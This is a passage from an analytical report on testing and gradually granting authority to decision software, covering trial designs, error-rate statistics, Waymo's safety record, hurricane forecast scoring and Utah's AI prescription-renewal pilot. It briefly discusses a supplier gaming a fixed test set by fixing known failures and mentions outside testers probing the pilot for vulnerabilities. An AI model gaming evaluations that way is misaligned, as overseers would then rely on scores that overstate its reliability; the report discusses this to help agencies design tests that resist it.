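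Randomising claim by claim, as Dane County did with hearings, can give the wrong answer when people change like this. Each caseworker would have the advice for about half of their claims. If this produces half of the habituation effect and half of the skilling effect, by month 3 caseworkers would get 93 claims in 100 right with the advice and 88.5 without it. The trial would show a gain of 4.5, more than twice the true global effect of 2, because using the program had made caseworkers worse at deciding without it.

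Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise people instead of cases, and to vary when they start and stop using the software. They call this a *stepped double wedge* design. A three-month version needs six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Start in month 2 | None | Advice | Advice |
| Start in month 3 | None | None | Advice |
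| Stop in month 2 | Advice | None | None |
| Stop in month 3 | Advice | Advice | None |

In month 3, the agency can estimate the global effect by comparing the "always" and "never" groups, and the immediate effect by comparing "start in month 3" with "never". It can estimate the habituation effect by comparing "always" with "start in month 3", and the skilling effect by comparing "stop in month 3" with "never". All the groups work during the same month, so a change in the law or a busy season affects them equally.

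The design needs a lot of staff. In an agency with a hundred caseworkers, a year-long trial with monthly steps would have 24 groups of about four people. With so few in each, one unusually good caseworker could distort a comparison. Quarterly steps would reduce the groups to eight. If the agency wants to know only the global effect, it would get a more precise answer by assigning each caseworker to always or never have the advice. The method also assumes that caseworkers don't influence each other, which is doubtful in a shared office. Randomising whole offices would help, but it would require many offices.

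### Deskilling

The best-known medical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find these growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

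If deskilling caused the whole drop, doctors who no longer had the AI's help were missing growths they would previously have found in about 6 patients out of 100. But the study compared results before and after exposure to the AI and did not randomise exposure, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier. The study is a good reason to measure the skilling effect elsewhere, but too weak to establish how large the effect usually is.

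As a compromise, institutions often use software only as an adviser and leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Deskilling would weaken this safeguard over time, because people who rely on the software would become worse at noticing its mistakes.

The skill caseworkers lose by using the program can also bias a comparative test towards the software. Suppose the benefits agency's program gets 89 claims in 100 right by itself. It would do worse than caseworkers who had never used it, who get 90 right, but better than caseworkers who had just stopped using it, who get 87. An agency that first gives everyone the advice, and later asks whether the program could do the job alone, may have only the weaker group left for comparison. To avoid this, it should choose some caseworkers at random before the rollout and keep them working without the program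 until the test ends. If the advice clearly helps, those caseworkers' applicants will be worse off without it, so the agency should keep the group no larger than the comparison needs.

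## Working out how long the test must run

The length of a comparative test depends mainly on how rare the serious errors are, how many cases the institution decides and how long outcomes take to appear. A busy agency looking for common mistakes may find them within a year, but a small office looking for rare disasters could need decades, and it would have replaced the software many times by then.

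### What a clean record proves

Suppose the benefits agency's program decides 250 claims without a serious error. If the program's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. At a rate of 1.2 percent, that chance is about 5 percent. The agency can therefore rule out rates above 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates.

The general version is called the *rule of three*. After *n* cases with no serious error, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so *np* is about 3.

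After 1,250 cases with no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.24 percent. At that rate, an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year could still wrongly leave 240 people without an income each year. One serious error among the 1,250 cases would raise the limit to about 0.38 percent. A few hundred cases can prove little, which matters for any trial that relaxes human review after a set number of cases, as Utah's trial of prescription software does.

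The rule assumes someone would have noticed every serious error. If checkers notice only half of them, the limit doubles. The rule also assumes future claims will resemble the ones in the test. If the program mishandles claims from people with foreign earnings, for example, a test at an office that never receives such claims will miss the flaw.

### Comparing two error rates

To show that the program is better than the caseworkers, the agency has to compare two error rates, which takes more cases. It first chooses how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. By convention, a test has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the *significance level*) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the *power*). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the number of claims needed in each group is about

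(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table applies the formula to an office that decides 10,000 claims a year and sends half to each group.

| Caseworkers' serious errors | Program's serious errors | Claims in each group | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | About 1 year |
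| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 9.4 years |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 353,000 | 71 years |

The number of errors matters more than the number of claims. In both the first and third rows, the agency can expect about 47 serious errors from the caseworkers and 23 from the program. When errors are ten times rarer, the agency needs ten times as many claims to observe the same number. An agency with 100,000 claims a year could finish the third test in about 11 months, provided all its offices use the same program in the same way.

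The formula assumes that the agency assigns claims to the groups at random, that it learns the right answer for every claim, and that one error does not make another more likely. The last assumption fails if the agency assigns whole caseworkers to each group, as Wang and Baiocchi recommend, because a careless caseworker makes many of the errors. A standard correction multiplies the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims per caseworker and *r* is the correlation between errors by the same person. If each caseworker handles 100 claims and the correlation is only 0.01, the test needs about twice as many claims.

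Silent running is quicker because each claim counts in both groups. The first test in the table then needs about 4,700 claims instead of 9,400, but it doesn't measure how applicants will behave once the program's decisions take effect.

The agency also has to wait for the last outcomes. If it relies on appeals to reveal wrong refusals, and appeals take 18 months, a test covering one year of claims takes two and a half years. The main report on the Dane County bail trial appeared four years after the last hearings. Examiners who review files straight away can shorten the wait, but they will miss errors that only appear when an applicant appeals with new evidence.

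### Looking at the results early

Few managers will wait nine years without looking at the results. If they stop the test as soon as the program appears to be ahead, they are more likely to be misled, because each look is another chance to mistake a random difference for a real one. Suppose the program and the caseworkers are equally good. If the agency looks only once, at the end, it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a difference. If it looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, the chance is 14 percent. With ten looks, it is 19 percent.

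*Sequential methods* correct this by requiring stronger evidence to stop early. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method, common in drug trials, an agency that plans to check the results five times can stop at the second check only if the difference is so large that chance would produce it in about one test in 800. At the fifth check, the threshold for a chance result is 4.1 percent, close to the usual 5 percent. The test needs at most about 3 percent more claims than one whose results are checked only once.

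If the agency wants to check the results at any time, it can keep a running score. Suppose the program and a caseworker decide the same claims, and the agency records every claim on which exactly one of them made a serious error. If they are equally good, each makes half of these errors. If the program makes half as many as the caseworkers, it makes a third of them. The score starts at 1. Each of these errors by a caseworker multiplies it by 4/3 (two-thirds divided by a half), and each by the program multiplies it by 2/3 (a third divided by a half).

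If the program is no better than the caseworkers, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks. After 20 errors by caseworkers and 6 by the program, the score is about 28 and the agency can stop the test. If the program makes half as many errors as the caseworkers, reaching 20 takes about 55 errors on average, but it could take far more by chance.

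The agency should require less evidence to stop a test when the program seems to be doing harm than when it seems to be outperforming the human decision-makers. Wrongly concluding that the program is harmful causes some delay, whereas wrongly concluding that it is better could put a worse decision-maker in charge.

### The driving record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Using the reasoning behind the rule of three, they found that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. The table gives their main results and the time that 100 cars would take, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

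| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

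If the cars were only 5 percent safer than people, proving it from deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. These figures are too low, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, mostly because cars became safer, so a program that beats the human rate at the start of a long test may not beat it at the end.

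Testers can't collect that many miles without putting the cars on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that safety may be impossible to measure accurately until very many driverless cars are in use. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, tests of particular scenarios, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives.

Ten years later, the evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers were 3 and 58.

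The company reached this result faster than expected from the 20 percent rows in the table because the difference was much larger than 20 percent. But Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but the result doesn't seem to depend on its choices. It used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and adjusted the human rate for the areas where its cars drive. It also assumed that 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, but without that assumption its cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, gives a similar figure of 81 percent over about 50 million miles.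 It also reports that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than people's, but the sample was small, and an official who had only the Austin data might have banned the cars.

### A failure the average could not show

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them earlier in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and had begun restoring them in late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring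 incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrections.

The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed this problem. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Including them would hardly have helped, since closures are rare and, according to the company, the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A program can therefore have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon situation. The failures of three cars in the same closure also look more like the result of one shared flaw than of separate bad luck.

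The incidents show that Waymo's first repair was inadequate. They don't show that its cars are worse than people on freeways, because people drive into closures too and there is no human rate for comparison. By the rule of three, Waymo would need its repaired cars to handle about 3,000 closures in a row correctly to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could reach that number much faster by staging closures on a test track or in simulation than by waiting for them on the road, although real closures may differ from staged ones. The benefits agency can do the same by assembling a few thousand files from claimants with unusual circumstances and reporting the results for each circumstance separately.

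### Scoring hurricane forecasts every year

The US National Hurricane Center runs an open-ended comparison between people and software. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict the storm's position and wind strength up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure how far off the official forecasts and the computer models were. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare models only when all of them made a forecast, so that missing a difficult forecast doesn't improve a model's score.

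Some seasons are easier to forecast than others. To allow for this, the center also calculates the error of a simple statistical model that knows only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved. The *skill* of a forecast is

100 × (*e*ᵦ − *e*) / *e*ᵦ

where *e*ᵦ is the simple model's error and *e* is the forecast's error. If the simple model misses by 200 miles and the forecasters by 60, their skill is 70 percent. An institution could use a similar measure in years when its cases are unusually hard.

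In 2025 the center used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. A model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts from two to five days ahead, even though the forecasters set accuracy records there. The model and the forecasters predicted the strength of Atlantic storms about equally well.

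The gap has since grown. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The DeepMind model's error in predicting a storm's path five days ahead was as much as 30 percent smaller than the forecasters', and its predictions of strength were again about as accurate as theirs.

These results are impressive because the baseline is forecasters who can consult the models. But the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors. The center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 named storms. A second good season, in more than one ocean, is therefore more convincing than additional forecasts from the first season would have been.

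The center also values consistency from one forecast to the next, which average error doesn't measure. A model's prediction can swing back and forth every few hours. DeepMind's did so at first for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September 2026, although it was still the most accurate for that storm. Forecasters change their predictions gradually, accepting slightly larger errors, because officials can't easily reverse an evacuation. A model that does well on one measure may also do badly on another. Lowry notes that a European AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting paths in 2025, but worse than simple climate averages at predicting strength.

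Hurricane forecasting suits this kind of test unusually well because the outcome is known within five days and a forecast doesn't change where the storm goes. The benefits agency has neither advantage in full, but it could still have the program and a caseworker separately decide a random sample of claims every year, including after the program has gained authority. It would then notice if either got worse.

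### Software that changes during the test

A more basic problem is that the software may not last as long as the test. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the DeepMind model entered official hurricane forecasting in 2025 and was among the best by the end of that season, although new models usually take years to refine. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of the recorded miles. If the benefits agency updated its program every six months, a test of nine and a half years would cover 19 versions, and the agency would still have little evidence about the latest one.

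Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, because dividing them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. It adds that most of the miles are recent, since the service has grown. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the company's cars have been safer than people so far, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose 18 of the agency's 19 versions make serious errors on 0.05 percent of claims and one does so on 0.5 percent, with equal numbers of claims. The pooled rate is 0.07 percent, which is below the caseworkers' 0.1 percent even though one version's rate was five times theirs.

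The agency could instead *freeze the version* until the test ends. This is the most reliable option because the results then apply to the program the agency would use, but it means going without improvements. If the frozen program errs on 3 percent of claims and a newer one would err on 2 percent, using the old one for 100,000 claims a year leads to 1,000 extra errors annually. The agency also can't refuse an urgent security repair, and a company that rents out its AI model may withdraw the old version before the test is over. Freezing is therefore practical for a test of about a year, but rarely for one lasting nine years.

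Another option is to *retest each update on a fixed set of cases* with known answers. This takes days, and because every version is tested on the same cases, evaluators can see which decisions have changed. If a new version makes no serious errors on 5,000 representative claims, its serious error rate is probably below 0.06 percent. However, the test provides no evidence about new kinds of claim or how people respond to the new version. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 1 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Each should make about 50 errors on 5,000 claims, but the best result will be about 37 by chance, making that version appear to have an error rate about a quarter lower than its true rate. If the supplier also learns which cases its program got wrong, it can fix those cases without improving the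 program's performance on others. The agency should keep the set secret and replace part of it every year.

A regulator can also *certify the process of updating*. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test each one. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This lets good updates reach patients quickly, but the regulator no longer examines each version itself and relies on the manufacturer's tests to catch the bad ones.

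Evidence that an updating process works accumulates slowly, because each update is only one case. After ten good updates in a row, the share of bad updates could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Waymo presumably tested its corrections after the May incidents before it resumed freeway rides, but its cars still drove into closures. A certified process therefore needs both tests before release and a way to withdraw an update quickly.

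Testers don't have to treat every update as an unknown program. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything about a car except its miles. The post favors asking how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, and describes later work that allows for changes to the car. Suppose an update leaves the serious error rate at 0.1 percent if it is good and raises it to 1 percent if it is bad. After 500 claims without a serious error, someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the update was bad should lower that to about 0.1 percent, while someone who started at 50 percent should lower it to about 1 percent. The method saves time only if the initial confidence is justified, and a supplier will usually start with more confidence than an outsider.

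A sensible policy for the benefits agency is to match the test to the size of the change. After a small repair, it can rerun the fixed set and have caseworkers and the new version decide the same claims for a few weeks. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old record provides little evidence about the new program's rare errors, and the agency should return it to silent running.

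## Handing over authority in stages

When the benefits agency moves its program out of silent running, it can hand over the 100,000 claims gradually. In a *staged handover*, the agency gives the program a little authority and adds more only if the results are good. This limits the harm from flaws that earlier tests missed and shows how many applicants will try to cheat once the program has real authority.

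An agency can use a clean record in one stage to estimate the likely harm in the next. If a program decides 3,000 claims without a serious error, the rule of three implies that its serious error rate is probably below 0.1 percent. If it then decides 10,000 claims, the agency should expect at most about 10 serious errors. An agency willing to risk 10 could therefore make each stage a little over three times as large as the clean record before it. This calculation assumes that applicants behave the same way in both stages, and they may not.

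A small stage can also hide the program's weakness to manipulation if its claims are scattered across the agency. Suppose that finding a trick costs $50,000, a false approval is worth $1,000, and the program decides a random 2 percent of claims. If a gang files 1,000 false claims, only about 20 will reach the program. Those are worth $20,000, so the trick isn't worth finding. Once the program decides every claim, the same 1,000 are worth $1 million. The agency would get an earlier warning by giving the program all the claims at one office that handles no more than 2 percent of the total. A gang that filed 100 false claims there could make $100,000, so the trick would be worth finding.

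The agency can also let the program approve claims before letting it refuse any, since wrong refusals usually do more harm than wrong approvals. Most people who cheat want their claims approved, so the agency would learn about cheating while caseworkers still made every refusal.

### Volokh's "AI Promotion"

Volokh calls the step from assistant to decision-maker the "AI Promotion". In his sequence, courts first use software to interpret for witnesses, and lawyers use it to write briefs. The software then drafts opinions for a judge to review, as a staff attorney would. Volokh argues that if judges consistently find the drafts persuasive enough to adopt, it makes sense to let the software decide. He compares this to a law firm making an associate a partner. He also suggests arbitration as a "test bench", which seems sensible because both sides can agree beforehand to accept the software's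 ruling.

The weakness of this trigger is that the adoption rate depends on how carefully the judge reads. If 8 percent of drafts are wrong and the judge catches half of them, the judge adopts 96 percent of all drafts. After a year of mostly good drafts, the judge may read faster and catch only a quarter of the wrong ones, which raises the adoption rate to 98 percent. The software then looks readier for promotion because the judge is checking it less carefully. A court can test for this by inserting a few drafts with known errors and withdrawing them before they take effect. If the judge adopts six out of ten of these, a high adoption rate is poor evidence that the other drafts are right.

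The comparison with a law firm also fails when the software changes. A new partner is the same person who did well as an associate, but a supplier can replace the model behind a program overnight. Any increase in a program's authority should therefore apply only to the version whose performance justified it.

### Conditions for promotion and demotion

The benefits agency might set these conditions before the handover begins:

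| What the program does | What people do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a decision | Caseworkers decide every claim | Over 3,000 claims, the program's recommendations would have done less harm than the decisions of caseworkers without its advice |
| Approves claims, subject to a check | Caseworkers confirm each approval before payment and make all refusals | No serious errors in 3,000 approvals, and caseworkers catch at least nine in ten planted errors |
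| Approves claims at one office with immediate effect | Caseworkers review each approval within a week and make all refusals | A year without a rise in errors, including errors caused by cheating |
| Approves and refuses claims at several randomly chosen offices | Auditors check 500 decisions a month | A year with less harm than at similar offices that kept caseworkers |
| Approves and refuses claims everywhere | Auditors continue, and caseworkers decide a random sample | None |

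Each condition for moving to the next stage needs a numerical threshold, a minimum number of cases, and a named, independent person who decides whether the program has met it. Without numbers, people can use almost any result to justify giving the program more authority.

The agency should need less evidence to reduce the program's authority than to expand it, and should act faster. If the program normally errs on 3 percent of claims, auditors who check 500 decisions a month should expect to find about 15 errors. The agency could automatically suspend the program's authority in any month with 25 or more. Chance alone would cause a suspension about one month in a hundred. If the error rate doubled, the rule would trigger a suspension in the first month about 85 percent of the time. A single error that could kill someone or make them homeless should be enough to suspend authority over similar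 claims while examiners investigate. These rules work only if the agency still employs the caseworkers who would have to take over.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has been trying a staged handover in medicine since January 2026. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. One of them, Doctronic, runs an AI health service that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets a period of 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

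A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The program compares this with prescription records in the Surescripts database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) put the number of eligible drugs at 192.

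The agreement divides the handover into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by licensed doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Accounts of these numbers differ. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors review the first 250 requests in each class of medicines, and then the next 1,000. In the signed agreement, the numbers refer to patients across the whole program, rather than requests in each class. There are at least nine classes in the agreement, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before every class reached phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so both accounts may have been right at different times.

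Counting patients separately by class would be much safer. If 4 percent of patients take blood thinners, the first 250 patients will include only about ten of them, and the program could finish phase one with almost no record on drugs that can cause fatal bleeding. By the rule of three, even no serious errors in all 250 patients would be consistent with as many as 12 among the next 1,000.

The agreement requires doctors to review every case in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent. With sampling, doctors would check renewals for about 100 patients instead of 1,000. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch.

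### The early results

Utah published results from the first five months in May. The program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. Doctors considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent too cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that gives:

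| Program | First doctor's view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Too cautious | 87 |

The company has cited 97 percent agreement with doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of recommended renewals that either of two doctors considered appropriate. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually found the renewal appropriate. In the table, the second doctor would have approved about 43 of the 65 doubtful renewals, bringing the total approved by either doctor to 698 out of 720, or 97 percent.

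Only the doubtful renewals got a second opinion. If second doctors are as strict as first doctors, they would also have questioned about 43 of the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved. Both doctors would then have approved only 612 of the 720, or 85 percent. The same data can therefore produce an agreement rate of 85, 91 or 97 percent, depending on whether a renewal needs the approval of both doctors, one chosen beforehand, or either. The people running a pilot should choose one of these rules before it starts.

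The program and the first doctor agreed in 848 of the 1,000 cases, or about 85 percent. Assuming doctors would have renewed every prescription that they thought the program had escalated needlessly, they would have approved 742, so a program that renewed everything without asking any questions would have agreed with them 74 percent of the time. Doctronic's program did better than that, but by less than the 91 percent figure suggests.

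Later figures are less encouraging. In October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had given the state. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two doctors disagreed with the program about 13 of the reviewed renewals over safety concerns. If those 13 were among the 600, they made up just over 2 percent, and at that rate 10,000 renewals without a doctor's review would include more than 200 like them. Injuries would be fewer, since many unsuitable renewals do no harm. An earlier status page from the state, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk in the disagreements reported by then as minor to moderate at most, and said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

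The gap between 2,317 and 600 is larger than a 72 percent recommendation rate would produce. Many requests probably ended before the program reached a decision, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up. Agreement rates don't include these requests, but a patient who goes without medicine after a failed request may be worse off than one who gets a slightly unsuitable renewal.

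### The doctors' objections

In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They argued that each renewal requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

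The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the program failed to meet safety benchmarks. The state also invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalations as they came in. The reply is convincing about phase one, because a bad recommendation can do little harm if a doctor has to approve it. But the board mainly objected to renewals without a doctor, and the letter's only condition for reaching that stage is that the program prove safe in the earlier phases, with no figure for what counts as safe.

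The state could have avoided part of this dispute. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic promised to share its results with the medical board, yet nobody told the board that the pilot existed. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that the pilot's five overseers were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

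Jaiswal and colleagues made a more specific criticism in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. According to Nonalgorithmic, they point out that public documents do not show that the program has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. The program is supposed to pass difficult cases to a doctor, but, as they put it, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may feel well and answer every question truthfully without triggering an escalation.

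The state had already conceded much of this. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that a full medical record can contain but Surescripts does not reliably show, including blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. It also acknowledged that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related complaint that the program, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who takes lisinopril.

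The memo's defence is that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with no more information than this. Doctors covering for a colleague approve long queues of requests with little review, telehealth doctors rarely have a patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and many of them could not use the program if it had to obtain a full record first. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, without requiring either.

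This is a fair argument about the baseline, but the answer depends on the patient. The program could easily be an improvement for someone who has no doctor and may otherwise run out of medicine. Someone whose own doctor would have ordered a blood test may be worse off. The memo also relies on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests for safe use.

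The office did propose tighter rules for some drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and require a doctor's visit after about 90 days for patients on certain blood thinners. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. The state removed one drug and clarified the process for others, according to *Healthcare AI*, its undated slides for the medical board. This is a sensible form of demotion, because it withdraws authority where the doubts are greatest and lets the rest of the pilot continue.

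Jaiswal and colleagues also object that nobody is clearly answerable for a harmful renewal. Responsibility could fall on the company, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms capped damages and said the company could not be liable for malpractice. In its memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

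### Utah's pilot as a comparative test

The pilot is a fairly good way to limit harm while a company develops a product, but it has serious gaps as a test of whether software should replace doctors in this task.

The doctors who review the program's decisions in the published results are not independent, because they work with Doctronic. They see the program's recommendation, which creates a risk of automation bias, and the information it has gathered. A reviewer who lacks the patient's blood tests will miss the same problems the program misses. The state has begun an independent review of the data, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are doing it. They should judge a random sample of cases from full medical records, without seeing the program's recommendation. If they work only from the program's notes, they will find errors in its reasoning but miss dangers it never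 asked about.

The pilot also doesn't measure how often doctors wrongly renew prescriptions for similar patients, so a 2 percent rate of safety concerns could be better or worse than ordinary practice. Doctronic sells video visits with doctors for $39, so the state could run a simple comparison. With patients' consent, it could randomly assign half the requests to those doctors and half to the program, then compare unsuitable renewals, missed doses and hospital visits over the next six months. It could report the results separately for patients with and without a regular doctor.

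The agreement names its benchmarks but sets no pass marks. In phase one they are the share of requests the program approves, how often it agrees with doctors, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are, and how quickly renewals go through. The company must report any harm it learns of, and an annual review covers clinical outcomes. But a program could do well on every benchmark while renewing drugs that patients should have stopped taking.

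The approval rate is a particularly poor benchmark because the company can raise it by making the program less cautious. After doctors had judged many escalations too cautious, Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. That would help some of the 87 patients in the table whose cases the program escalated needlessly, but the program might also approve medications for some of the 193 whose cases it was right to escalate. Its earlier record would also no longer describe the program in use.

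Doctors review few renewals once the program reaches phase three. If the program renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are unsafe, doctors who check a random 5 percent have only a 40 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. Checking 10 percent raises the chance to 65 percent. The state could make better use of the same number of checks by reviewing a larger share of the riskier drugs and a smaller share of vitamins and allergy tablets, which are also on the list.

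Evidence of benefit is missing too. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promised that the pilot would track whether patients take their medicine, along with costs and safety, and that the state would publish the findings. About three months after the launch, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the measurements for later phases. Safety has to come first, but the case for the program depends on helping patients who would otherwise miss doses, and the state can't decide how much risk is worth taking until it knows how many there are.

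The pilot will reveal little about manipulation, even in phase three. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state concluded that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. Few people would go to much trouble to trick the software into giving them another month of blood pressure tablets. Excluding controlled substances is a good safety rule, but it removes the patients with the strongest reason to lie. A clean record in the pilot would therefore be weak support for letting similar software prescribe opioids.

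In October 2026 Utah expanded the experiment. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the new uses. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), one system is now allowed to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names pilots by four companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

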